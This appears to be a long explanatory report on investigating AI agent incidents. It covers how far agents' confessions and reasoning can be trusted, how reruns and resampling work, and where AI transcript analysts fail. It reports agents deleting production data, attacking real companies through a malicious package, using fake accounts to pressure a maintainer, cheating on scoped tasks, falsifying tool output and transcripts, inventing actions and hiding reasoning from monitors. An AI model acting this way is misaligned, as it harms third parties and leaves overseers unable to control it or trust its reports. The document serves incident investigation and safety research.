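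The rollback could also have removed evidence. The Stack quotes a description, apparently from Replit's documentation, of a rollback that reverses both database changes and the AI's conversation context. Anyone restoring data this way should first save a copy of the conversation, because the rollback may erase the agent's explanation.

### Four kinds of self-report

How much to trust a self-report depends partly on what information the model had when it wrote the report. Suppose an agent moves a company's backup files to a new disk, and some go missing.

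| Account | Example | What the model could base it on |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before an action | "The old disk is nearly full, so I'll move the backups." | The text in its context window and its internal processing at that moment |
| Status message during the run | "All 200 backups are on the new disk." | Tool results, if it checked and they are still in its context |
| Answer from the same run, questioned later | "I moved them because the old disk was nearly full." | Whatever remains of the run in its context, and perhaps limited access to its earlier internal states |
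| Answer from a fresh instance with only the log | "I moved them to free up space." | The log |

A fresh instance of the agent knows about the earlier work only from the log. If the log contains only commands, the instance can't know that the old disk was nearly full, so it offers the most likely reason for moving the files. Because it writes "I", this guess sounds like a memory. An engineer could make the same guess from the same log, and neither guess would add to the evidence in the log.

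A status message may report something the agent assumed but never checked. If an agent reports that it copied 200 files, it may have counted them on the new disk, or it may have started the copying and assumed that it would finish. The transcript usually shows which happened, because a real check leaves a tool call and a result.

Whether a model is a witness to a run or only a reader of its records depends on which model it is and what text it is given. A model carries no private memory of a run into other conversations. It works from the text the scaffold gives it at each step. If investigators give the same model exactly the text it had at step 100, including its instructions and reasoning, it is in practically the same position as the original run at that step. Anthropic questions its models this way by cutting off a saved transcript at a chosen point, inserting a question from a human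 and generating an answer. A different model, or the same model with only a summary, could not stand in for the original run.

After compaction, even the run that did the work may know its early steps only from a summary, so its later answers about those steps can be no better than the summary.

### What a confession adds to the log

According to Tom's Hardware, when Lemkin pressed Replit's agent, it admitted that it had "made a catastrophic error in judgment", panicked, run database commands without permission and destroyed all production data.

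| Claim | What could check it |
|---|---|
| It ran commands without permission | The command log and Lemkin's instructions |
| It destroyed all production data | The database and its backups, from which Lemkin recovered the data |
| It panicked | No ordinary log |

The admission about permission only repeats what an investigator could read in the log. The claim about the data overstates the loss. The claim of panic is the only new information, and there is little reason to believe it. Models learn to write from human text, in which people who have made a terrible mistake often say they panicked. Lemkin also asked the agent to rate the severity of its actions out of 100. A high score would show that the model, like any reader, could recognise a disaster from a description.

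A confession is more useful when it identifies a particular action. In another case, Google's coding agent Gemini CLI deleted files belonging to Anurag Gupta, who was trying it out. In the exchange Gupta published, the agent wrote that it had failed "completely and catastrophically". It also suggested that its command to create a destination folder had failed without its noticing, so its later commands had moved the files to a place that didn't exist. The apology is useless as evidence, but someone can check the suggestion about the folder against the disk.

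During a security test, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that it had mistaken for the test's fictional target. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how researchers questioned the model at various points in the saved transcript. In one similarly useful answer, the model listed things it should not have done, including a request that had probably deleted a real user's account. The transcript contains more than 2,000 actions, so being pointed to one harmful request saves time. The attack timeline confirms that the model deleted an account.

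When researchers asked the model whether it was authorised to access the company's system, it said yes in 75% of its answers. They then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's production system, and the model conceded every time that it did not. An investigator who asked only the first question would have reported a sincere mistake about permission, while one who asked only the second might have reported that the model knew it had no permission. The transcript doesn't support either conclusion well, because the model's reasoning during the attack hardly considered permission at all. It treated the company as part of the exercise because its network could reach the site and the names matched. The model may therefore have formed both judgements only when it was asked.

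### Do agents admit to breaking the rules?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this on a larger scale in July 2026. It gave five models hacking tasks with a defined scope and explicit rules, and counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the scope or broke a rule. An AI monitor read each run's reasoning and actions to find violations. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that each model did 475 runs and that the share with cheating ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. According to The Decoder, these are minimum figures because the monitor may have missed some cases.

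When AISI asked the models about their conduct afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time. Even when they acknowledged actions that met AISI's definition of cheating, they often described those actions as permitted. In those cases the models disagreed with AISI about how to classify the actions. This suggests asking an agent which systems it accessed before asking whether it cheated, since it may answer the first question correctly and still deny that it broke a rule.

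AISI reports, in a passage quoted by CyberScoop, that when models cheated they "often did not reason about it in their chain-of-thought". An investigator who searched only the reasoning would therefore miss some of the cheating, but the commands would still be in the transcript.

OpenAI has tried to make admissions more reliable through training. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar and colleagues trained a version of GPT-5 to write a confession after its answer, listing the instructions it was supposed to follow and stating whether it did. The training rewards the confession only for honesty, and an admission does not reduce the reward for the answer. In tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model misbehaved without admitting it in an average of 4.4% of cases.

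That figure is easy to misread. It is the share of all cases that contained unadmitted misconduct, rather than the share of misconduct that the model failed to admit:

share of misconduct not admitted = 4.4% / share of cases with misconduct

If a model misbehaves without admitting it in 4.4% of all cases, the share of its misconduct that it fails to admit depends on how often it misbehaves. That share is 11% if the model misbehaves in 40% of cases and 44% if it misbehaves in 10%. An investigator who already knows that something went wrong needs this share rather than the overall 4.4%.

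Joglekar and colleagues also found that in many cases where a model failed to confess, it had not recognised its mistake. Training a model to be honest about what it recognises does little for these cases. A model that has convinced itself that an action is permitted could write a sincere confession that omits the action.

### Reasons that models leave out and actions they invent

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions a known influence on their answers. Models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. If a model changed its answer to the hinted one, the hint had very probably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

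In a further experiment, the researchers trained a model in six settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer and training rewarded that answer. The model learned to use the hint more than 99% of the time, but in five of the settings it mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of cases. These models are old now, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but the AISI results show that the general problem remained in 2026.

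The hint experiments measure only what models omit, but a model can also invent actions. In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), Chowdhury and colleagues at Transluce describe conversations in which OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code, although it had no tool to do so. When users challenged the results, it sometimes invented further details, such as a laptop on which it had done the calculation or a mistake in copying a number.

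One of the explanations the researchers proposed is that o3 could no longer read its reasoning from earlier turns, because the software removed it before the next turn began. If a user then asked how it had obtained an answer, the model could see the answer but not the reasoning behind it, so it had to infer how it might have produced the answer. Before questioning an agent about its earlier reasoning, an investigator should therefore find out whether the scaffold keeps that reasoning.

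If an agent claims to have done something it didn't do, the claim is fairly easy to expose because the scaffold records tool calls. For example, an agent that says it tested a backup but made no call to do so is wrong. If the agent leaves out a reason for what it did, the omission is harder to find because the reason may not be recorded anywhere.

### Can a model observe its own processing?

An agent's later answer about what it did would deserve more weight if models could examine the internal activity that produced their decisions. Some evidence suggests that they can, but not reliably.

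In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Anthropic researcher Lindsey (2025) tested whether a model can notice and report changes to its own internal activity. Lindsey found the pattern of activity that corresponds to a concept, added it to the model's processing during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed anything unusual. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the addition and named the concept about 20% of the time. It almost never claimed to notice something when nothing had been added. A positive answer was therefore informative, but the model missed most of the additions.

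Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to questioning an agent about its intentions. Lindsey inserted an unrelated word into the model's response, as if the model had written it, and asked whether it had meant to write it. The model usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey had also added the corresponding concept to the model's earlier internal activity, the model more often said it had intended the word and gave a reason. Its answer therefore seemed to depend on its earlier internal activity and not only on the text. But the reason was false, because Lindsey had inserted the word.

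Models can also describe a method they did not use. When Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, they found one process estimating the sum and another working out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard method of carrying the one. An agent's explanation of why it chose a command could likewise describe why people usually choose such commands.

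### How Anthropic changed its diagnosis

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic learned the danger of trusting a model's account. On 30 July it published its first report on Claude models that had broken into real organisations during security tests. The tests' instructions stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs a test). According to the report, the models attacked real systems because they believed, arguably reasonably, that everything they could reach was part of a simulation.

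In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 was given the task of breaking into a fictional company. It found instructions for the company's developers to install a Python package that did not exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software, and wait for its target to install it. Early on, the model wrote that the site's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet". In its next piece of reasoning, it acknowledged that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an attack and not acceptable, but then concluded that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated.

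The model had poor reasons for that conclusion. It did not recognise the organisations that had certified the websites' security, and it treated the systems' date of 2026 as proof that somebody had staged the environment. After many failed attempts to register an account, it published the package, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's leaked credentials to enter a live database. When automated scanners installed the package, the model mistook them for scripted actors in the exercise.

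In its July report, Anthropic described the model's early doubt, its poor reasons for dismissing that doubt and its view of the scanners as scripted actors, but still accepted that the model had believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that judgement on 9 September, after researchers had tested the explanation the model gave in the transcript. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It attributed the incidents instead to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing.

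They first showed other instances of Mythos 5 the results of the model's tool calls, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. These instances judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated the evidence as real in three cases, or about 1% of its actions. It had described the evidence as part of the simulation in 72% and taken no position in 27%.

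The comparison is slightly unfair to the original run, because nobody had asked the model to classify anything. But even excluding the cases where it took no position, it called only about 1.5% of the evidence real. A stronger objection is that the original instructions said there was no internet access, which gave the model a legitimate reason for doubt that the other instances lacked. That could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it, because an unreleased Claude research model given the same false instruction recognised 31% of the evidence as real while deliberating about the question. Separate instances of that model classified 66% as real. Anthropic warns that the two models' results are not fully comparable, because Mythos 5 hardly deliberated.

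The researchers then questioned Mythos 5 at many points in the transcript about whether its actions might affect real systems.

| Point in the run | Answers acknowledging possible real effects |
|---|---|
| Soon after it committed to the plan, around action 70 | about 88% at the peak |
| Around action 250 | about 15% |
| After the first compaction, including when it published the package | close to zero |
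| After the second compaction, around action 1,690 | about 40%, then about 30% |

As the run continued, the model encountered more evidence that it was on the real internet, which should have made it less confident that it was in a simulation, but it became more confident. Its confidence jumped after the second compaction, so shortening the text may have changed its account. An investigator who questioned the model only when the package was published would have concluded that it had never suspected any harm.

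The answers also depended on the stated audience. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question and 27% when the question described the answer as a private note that operators would not see. It did so in 13% of answers just after dangerous actions and 17% after other actions. Anthropic regards both effects as modest, and the second is small enough that it may be due to chance.

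When the model admitted some chance of harm, researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the admission and insisted that the environment was simulated. It stopped or reduced its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it first estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. The researchers pointed out that it had promised not to proceed against a real target. It then called the 5% a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2%, without any new evidence about the target.

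Anthropic argues that such contradictory answers can't all be honest reports of the model's beliefs, but the model may not have a settled belief. It might form a new opinion each time, influenced by the question and by what it is already doing. Its answers would then be unreliable even if none of them was a lie. Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading, which fits this explanation.

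The researchers also used interpretability tools, including one that describes a model's internal activity in ordinary language. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly referred to a simulation, the description suggested that something was real. The model may have had doubts it did not write down, but the tool sometimes invents content, and Anthropic treats the result as weak support. Rerunning the model with altered evidence gave stronger support, because clearer signs of a real target changed what it wrote much more than what it did.

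The research model's apparent honesty is harder to interpret. Researchers told it that it had treated signs of a simulation as decisive and explained away signs of reality, then asked whether this was biased. It agreed at least partly every time, and fully in 60% of answers. Anthropic contrasts this favourably with Mythos 5. But the question contained the accusation, so a model inclined to agree with people might have accepted it anyway. Asking the same question about unbiased reasoning would show how much the model's agreement reflects honesty.

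The July report mainly recommended better isolation and monitoring of tests. Because the diagnosis had changed, in September Anthropic also examined how it had trained Mythos 5. It found no single cause of the biased reasoning, but concluded that it should not have left out some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible.

UK AISI reached a similar view of Mythos 5 after a separate incident in its own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

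*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 again frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies produced similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. The researchers recommend treating harmful conduct as important evidence about a model even if the model wrote in its reasoning that the environment was a simulation. Otherwise, a model could avoid suspicion by writing this.

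### When written reasoning is good evidence

Despite the Mythos 5 case, an agent's reasoning can still help investigators. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the agents' reasoning explained conduct that would otherwise have made little sense.

Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags and could produce the correct flag for any task. An investigator with only the server logs might wonder why agents that already had the answers went on to attack another company. Wijk and colleagues found from the transcripts that the agents did so because they mistakenly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. The agents called any agent that had already seen its flag "poisoned", because they thought the flag's early appearance would give that agent away.

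This belief explains why agents wanted to tamper with their transcripts and why some warned newcomers not to look at their own flags. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack on Hugging Face seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Hugging Face, which could not see the agents' reasoning, had inferred that they wanted the solutions.

There are good reasons to believe the agents here. They acted as if they held the belief they reported, including by giving warnings that would have been pointless otherwise. Many also wrote that the attack was outside their task, which is more credible than an excuse because it counts against them.

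Mythos 5's reasoning was also reliable in some respects. It described its plan to publish a package, its search for an email address and its reasons for choosing that route, and then acted as it had described. But the claim it used to justify the plan was unreliable. An investigator can therefore believe an agent's statement of what it is about to do once the next tool call confirms it, while still doubting its explanation of why the action is harmless.

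A model's written reasoning is also likely to omit less when the task is too hard to do without it. A model can use a hint in a multiple-choice question without writing anything about it, but it would have much more difficulty organising a long attack with hundreds of other agents without working out the plan in text. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons and colleagues distinguish between reasoning that a model needs for its task and reasoning that merely accompanies an answer. Even when a model needs to write out its reasoning, it may still leave out its reason for doing the task.

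An agent can also report an action accurately while leaving out its reason. If it writes that it copied a password to test a connection, it may have had another purpose, but the password is still worth looking for in its files. Despite its experience in July, Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than its other methods, because researchers have the most practice interpreting them. That seems reasonable as long as someone tests the explanations that excuse the agent.

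### How to question an agent

Investigators can question an agent in ways that are impossible with a person. A human witness can't forget the first interview before the second, but investigators can put every question to a new copy of the run. That makes the following procedure possible:

1. Save the transcript, the exact input at each step, the agent's files and the model version before anyone questions the agent or restores the system. If the original model is no longer available, treat any answer from another model as a reader's opinion.
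2. Use a new copy for each question, so that one answer can't influence the next. Question the run at several points, especially just before the harmful action.
3. Ask openly at first ("What have you done with the database?"), then about particular actions, and only then about reasons. Avoid words such as "cheat" or "authorised" until the agent has described what it did.
4. Ask each important question many times and in opposite forms. Report all the answers instead of the most striking one.
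5. Put the same accusation to the agent about a harmless step. If it confesses there too, its confession to the harmful step means little.
6. Compare every claim about an action with the tool calls and an external record. Mark claims about motive that no record can test.

Asking an agent the same question more times measures more precisely how consistent its answer is, but a consistent answer can still be wrong. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that had broken into another organisation's systems said in every answer that it was authorised. Its targets were unrelated outsiders, but it never identified them as such.

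Suppose an agent emailed a customer list to an outside address, and a reset erased the record of its steps just before the email. Investigators put each question to 50 new copies of the agent, all given the surviving text.

| Question or source | Result |
|---|---|
| "What happened to the customer list?" | 48 of 50 say that they emailed it |
| "Did somebody ask you to send it?" | 41 of 50 say yes |
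| "Did you send it without anybody asking?" | 37 of 50 say yes |
| Mail server's log | One email with the list attached, at 16:20 |

The answers about the email are consistent, and the mail server confirms them. The answers about whether anybody asked for the list are unusable, because most answers to one question contradict most answers to the other. The copies seem to agree with whatever the question suggests, which is unsurprising because the reset removed the text they would need to answer it. The investigators can report that the agent sent the list, but they should look for a request in the agent's inbox and the company's chat records instead of asking the agent again.

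## What does running the agent again show?

Investigators can also let copies of an agent act instead of asking them questions. Suppose an agent is freeing up space on a company's disk. Its user adds "Get rid of anything old", and at step 60 the agent deletes a folder of records about current customers. Investigators can restore the situation at step 59 and see how often copies delete the folder. They don't need the agent to explain itself correctly, but the result depends on how closely the restored situation matches the original.

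### Three ways to repeat a run

Replay rebuilds the state the agent was in without needing to run the model. A program goes through the transcript and either supplies the recorded results in order or carries out each recorded command on a copy of the original files. Investigators might discover this way that a folder had the misleading name "customers_old". Replay can't show how likely the agent was to do something else.

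Resampling means running the model many times from a recorded point and counting how often it takes the same action. To test a suspected cause, investigators change one thing in the recorded text, such as the sentence the user added, then resample and compare the two rates.

| Procedure | What it can show | What someone must have saved |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded outputs | The files and tool results at a given step | The starting files, every command and result in order, and the versions of the tools |
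| Resampling from a recorded point | How often the model repeats the action | The exact model version, the full input at that point and the settings, plus tool results and files if the reruns continue for several steps |
| Resampling after one change | Whether the change raises or lowers that rate | The same material, used for both changed and unchanged reruns |

The full input is everything the model received at that step, including the system prompt, tool descriptions and any summary that replaced earlier text. The exact version matters because a developer may update a model without changing its name.

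### Why an identical rerun can differ

A setting called temperature controls how randomly the system chooses each token. At temperature zero the system always chooses the most probable token, so the same input should produce the same text every time, but in practice it often doesn't.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test in which a Qwen3 model received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, but then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

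The differences start with rounding, which can make a total depend on the order of the additions. If a computer keeps only three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

A language model can generate different text from the same input because a server handles several users' requests together, in a batch, and divides up its sums differently for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which the user can't see or control. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference in a sum can change which one the model outputs, and the rest of the text then builds on that token. Thinking Machines Lab found that the unpredictable order in which a chip's many processors finish, a common explanation for these differences, plays no part when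 a language model generates text.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics chips can also change a model's output. The problem is worse for models that reason at length, because a small early difference can grow into a different chain of thought. An investigator who wants to repeat a run exactly therefore needs a record of the hardware too.

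Rewriting the calculations so that their order doesn't depend on the batch can remove the differences, but it makes the model slower. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short requests took 26 seconds with the normal software, 55 seconds with the first rewritten version and 42 seconds with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a later version that is about 34% slower than normal.

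The developer would have to be using the slower software before an incident. If it switches afterwards, the reruns will match each other but not necessarily the original. If the original run did use such software, and the developer saved the starting number for its random choices, investigators could regenerate the agent's text exactly and detect any later edits to its recorded reasoning. But to estimate how likely an action was, they need reruns that vary, because a thousand identical reruns would show only one outcome.

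### What 20 reruns can establish

Suppose investigators resample the disk-cleaning agent 20 times from just before the deletion, then another 20 times without the sentence "Get rid of anything old".

| Input | Reruns that delete the folder | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 14 of 20 | 70% | 46% to 88% |
| Without the sentence | 3 of 20 | 15% | 3% to 38% |

The difference is 55 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 25 to 73. If the sentence had no effect, chance would produce a gap this large in only about one experiment in a thousand. The reruns are therefore good evidence that the sentence raised the risk in this situation, but the size of the increase is quite uncertain.

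They do not prove that the sentence caused the deletion that actually happened, because the agent sometimes deletes the folder without it. At the measured rates, 100 runs with the sentence would include about 70 deletions, and 100 runs without it about 15. So at most 15 of the 70 deletions would have happened anyway, and the sentence made the difference in at least this share:

(70 − 15) / 70 ≈ 79%

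The reruns don't show whether the real deletion was among the 79%. With samples this small, the true share could also be below 40%. An investigator could reasonably write that the sentence probably contributed to the deletion, but not that the agent would have left the folder alone without it.

Removing an ambiguous sentence also shortens the instructions and changes what comes just before the agent's next step. To check whether the ambiguity mattered, investigators could replace the sentence with a clear one ("Delete log files older than 30 days") and, separately, remove an unrelated sentence. They should choose these tests in advance, because someone who tries 20 changes that have no effect should expect about one to look significant at the usual 5% level.

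The step at which the rerun starts can also affect the answer. If the agent had already written at step 40 that it would delete the folder, removing the user's sentence at step 59 would leave that plan in the text. The copies might well follow the plan and delete the folder anyway, which would make the sentence look harmless.

Sometimes the original test already includes repeated runs. In UK AISI's test of Mythos 5, for example, Anthropic reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. That is a rate of 21%, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 36%, so the conduct was not rare, though it occurred in a minority of runs.

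### Anthropic's reruns of its 2026 incidents

Anthropic resampled three transcripts from the tests in which its models broke into real organisations' systems. In reruns longer than one step, a Claude model simulated the tool results. Another AI model judged whether each rerun contained the action in question.

| Model and starting point | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to uploading a malicious package | None, stronger signs of a real system, or stronger signs of a simulation | About 45% acted outside the sandbox in each case |
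| Mythos 5, similar test | A line stating that the host was live on the public internet | 0% uploaded the package by the original route |
| Opus 4.7, attacking a real company | None | 69% acted against the company |
| | A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| | A banner stating that access was not permitted | 23% |
| | A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |
| Internal research model, on recognising a real company | None | 5.5% backed off within ten actions |
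| | The company's details made to look fictional | 0% |
| | A neutral sentence added to the model's reasoning | 14% |
| | A sentence saying that the environment was real | 100% |
| | A sentence saying that it was simulated | 0% |

The signs of a real system increased the share of reruns in which Mythos 5 said its target might be real, from about 11% to 88%, but it attacked about as often as before. A mistaken belief that it was in a simulation is therefore a poor explanation for the attack. The explicit line about the public internet did change its behavior, although in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead.

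Opus 4.7 responded strongly to evidence that it lacked permission, so the absence of a clear prohibition probably contributed to its attack. Evidence that the company was real had no measurable effect, but the published percentages are consistent with only 48 reruns per condition. With that many, a real change of nearly 20 points in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

In the actual incident, the research model recognised that its target was a real company and stopped attacking it. It rarely did so when Anthropic repeated the moment, and Anthropic concludes that the restraint may have been luck. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If its decisions are linked, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

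Adding the neutral sentence raised the rate from 5.5% to 14%, perhaps by chance, so 14% is the better baseline for measuring the effect of the sentence about a real environment.

Anthropic also changed the research model's instructions to let it abandon a broken task without penalty. In every rerun, the model then gave up within four turns of discovering that its target had gone offline. So it probably went looking for other targets partly because it had no easy way to quit.

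The position of a change in the transcript can matter as much as its content. Anthropic added a reminder to the Mythos 5 transcript that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped immediately in 90% of reruns when the reminder came last, in 55% when one model turn followed it, and in 40% when three did. Without the reminder, it never stopped. An investigator who tested the reminder at only one position could seriously misjudge how much a clearer instruction would have helped.

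Anthropic then gave the transcripts to other models and counted how often they did not proceed at the next turn.

| Transcript | Model that produced it | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5's | about 23% | 100% | about 85% |
| Research model's | near 0% | near 0% | about 75% |
| Opus 4.7's | about 17% | just under 50% | about 82% |

The newer models mostly did better, but they were responding to another model's earlier decisions, and for only one turn. The figures also depend on what counts as proceeding. Starting from the same point in its own transcript, Mythos 5 went ahead about 77% of the time in this test but acted outside the sandbox about 45% of the time in the earlier test, which covered five turns and used a different measure.

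A different kind of experiment produced a still higher figure for Mythos 5. Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise with no permitted solution and ran the models from the beginning. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic warns that these rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment, because an AI auditor was actively trying to provoke misconduct. The 82% also doesn't measure how likely Mythos 5 would be to repeat its real attack.

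Anthropic also built a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. None of the eight production models it tested carried out the attack. Anthropic also tested a version of Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained in settings that encourage reward hacking, or earning rewards in unintended ways. That version carried out the attack in 38% of runs. This result makes OpenAI's own explanation, that training had reinforced complex cheating, more plausible, but it can't confirm it because both the model and the environment were different.

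### When a faithful rerun is impossible

Outside investigators couldn't rerun the internal model behind most of the July attack because OpenAI had withdrawn it. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the same tests, but rerunning it on the other model's transcripts would show only how Sol responds to them. Anthropic's results suggest Sol would be a poor substitute. From the same point in the transcript of Anthropic's research model, the share of reruns that did not proceed ranged from near 0% to about 85% across models.

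Even with the right model, the recorded tool results are useful only while the rerun follows the original. If a copy of the disk-cleaning agent lists a different folder at step 59, the transcript won't contain a result for that command. Investigators can run the command on a restored copy of the disk, but they can't restore the whole internet. PyPI, for example, removed Mythos 5's malicious package in less than an hour. Connecting the rerun agent to live websites could also repeat the attack. Simulated results avoid that danger but may be unrealistic, and the later steps of the rerun then depend partly on whoever or whatever made up those results.

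The July case is even harder because the agents were answering each other. If a copy of one agent posted a new request on the message board, investigators would have to invent the replies or rerun other agents too.

If the log is missing text that the original model had read, the rerun's input will be missing it too. For example, if the log omits the project file that led a coding agent to delete a directory, the copies would rarely delete it, and investigators might wrongly conclude that the original deletion was a fluke. A container reset that removed steps from the log can be less of a problem if it also erased them from the agent's own context, because a copy that starts after the reset then has everything the agent still had.

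False tool output affects replay and resampling differently. Wijk and colleagues explain that the July agents faked results by running a different command from the one shown in the transcript. Replaying the commands in the transcript would therefore rebuild the wrong state. Resampling should still use the false result, because the original model received it too.

### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave differently in a rerun because it suspects the situation is artificial. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended.

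Voicing suspicion doesn't mean the model can reliably recognise a test, since it might raise the same suspicion during real work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found that four earlier models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, performed close to chance when asked to tell simulated agent runs from real use.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested may also have no effect on what it does. In Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2, interpretability tools linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic says little about how those choices changed, or whether they became better or worse. An investigator needs this information to correct a rate estimated from reruns.

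A model might behave well because it expects someone to grade it, or badly because it thinks nobody can get hurt. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, Mythos 5 described at least part of the situation as fake in every run where it did severe harm. In 76% of those runs it treated the whole environment as simulated, and in the rest it thought the people or organisations it met were bots or actors. The model was right about this, which it had not been in the real incident.

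The same doubt applies to comparisons between models. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they noticed the test. Reruns in which the models never suspect a test would help settle this, but a model like Mythos 5.2 may produce very few of them.

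Resampling a real transcript reduces the problem, because most of the text comes from the original situation. Investigators can also count how many reruns mention a test. Suppose 2 of the 20 unchanged reruns of the disk-cleaning agent mentioned one, but 15 of the 20 reruns without the user's sentence did. The drop from 14 deletions to 3 might then have happened because the agent suspected a test, not because the instruction was missing. These counts are minimums, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on UK AISI's research, reports that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving content out of their reasoning when told to.

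## Can AI systems be trusted to read the evidence?

Investigators use AI models to read transcripts as well as to rerun them, because people can't read fast enough. One million tokens is about 750,000 words of ordinary English, which takes about 50 hours to read. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 transcripts from the July attack, many several million tokens long. Even if each transcript were only one million tokens long, one person would have needed more than 30 working years to read them all.

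The team therefore left most of the reading to analysis agents, AI agents that search and summarise evidence for investigators. These ran mainly on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, used roughly $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The team believes it could not have done the investigation in the time available without them, but it also found that they were often unreliable.

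### From a thousand transcripts to a few passages

The work had three stages:

1. **Sweeps.** The team described a behavior, such as attacking Hugging Face or trying to warn a human. GPT-5.6 Sol then looked for it in every transcript, one context window at a time. It listed the relevant entries, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. The team ran twelve such sweeps over the full set.
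2. **Follow-up.** An analysis agent read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the others. It searched the surrounding transcript, sometimes sent a subagent to read the whole of it, and wrote a report.
3. **Spot checks.** The investigators read reports and parts of many transcripts.

Analysis agents chose most of the passages that people read in the spot checks, which made the checks less independent. The investigators also ran out of time to read much of the output on large joint projects, team structures and the evasion of security checks.

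### What the analysis agents got wrong

Some errors were omissions. An agent preparing an early chart left out a large amount of data, and nobody noticed for some time. A sweep for deception missed the falsified tool output, which the team found during follow-up work. The team then added a sweep for transcript tampering, but it also missed known cases. The team thinks most of these were missed because agents used complicated background programs to falsify the output, and the classifier struggled to follow them.

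Other errors were inventions or false alarms. One agent reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Another searched all the transcripts for anything interesting, and many of its claims did not hold up when the team checked them. The sweep for agents that considered warning a human produced ten hits, of which only three to six were real.

The most worrying errors favoured the agents under investigation. One analysis agent described the code change labelled "isolated diagnostics" without making clear that the change was malicious and the label deceptive. When the team asked another analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first account might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. Those agents were also taking part in the attack, so their approval did not excuse the change.

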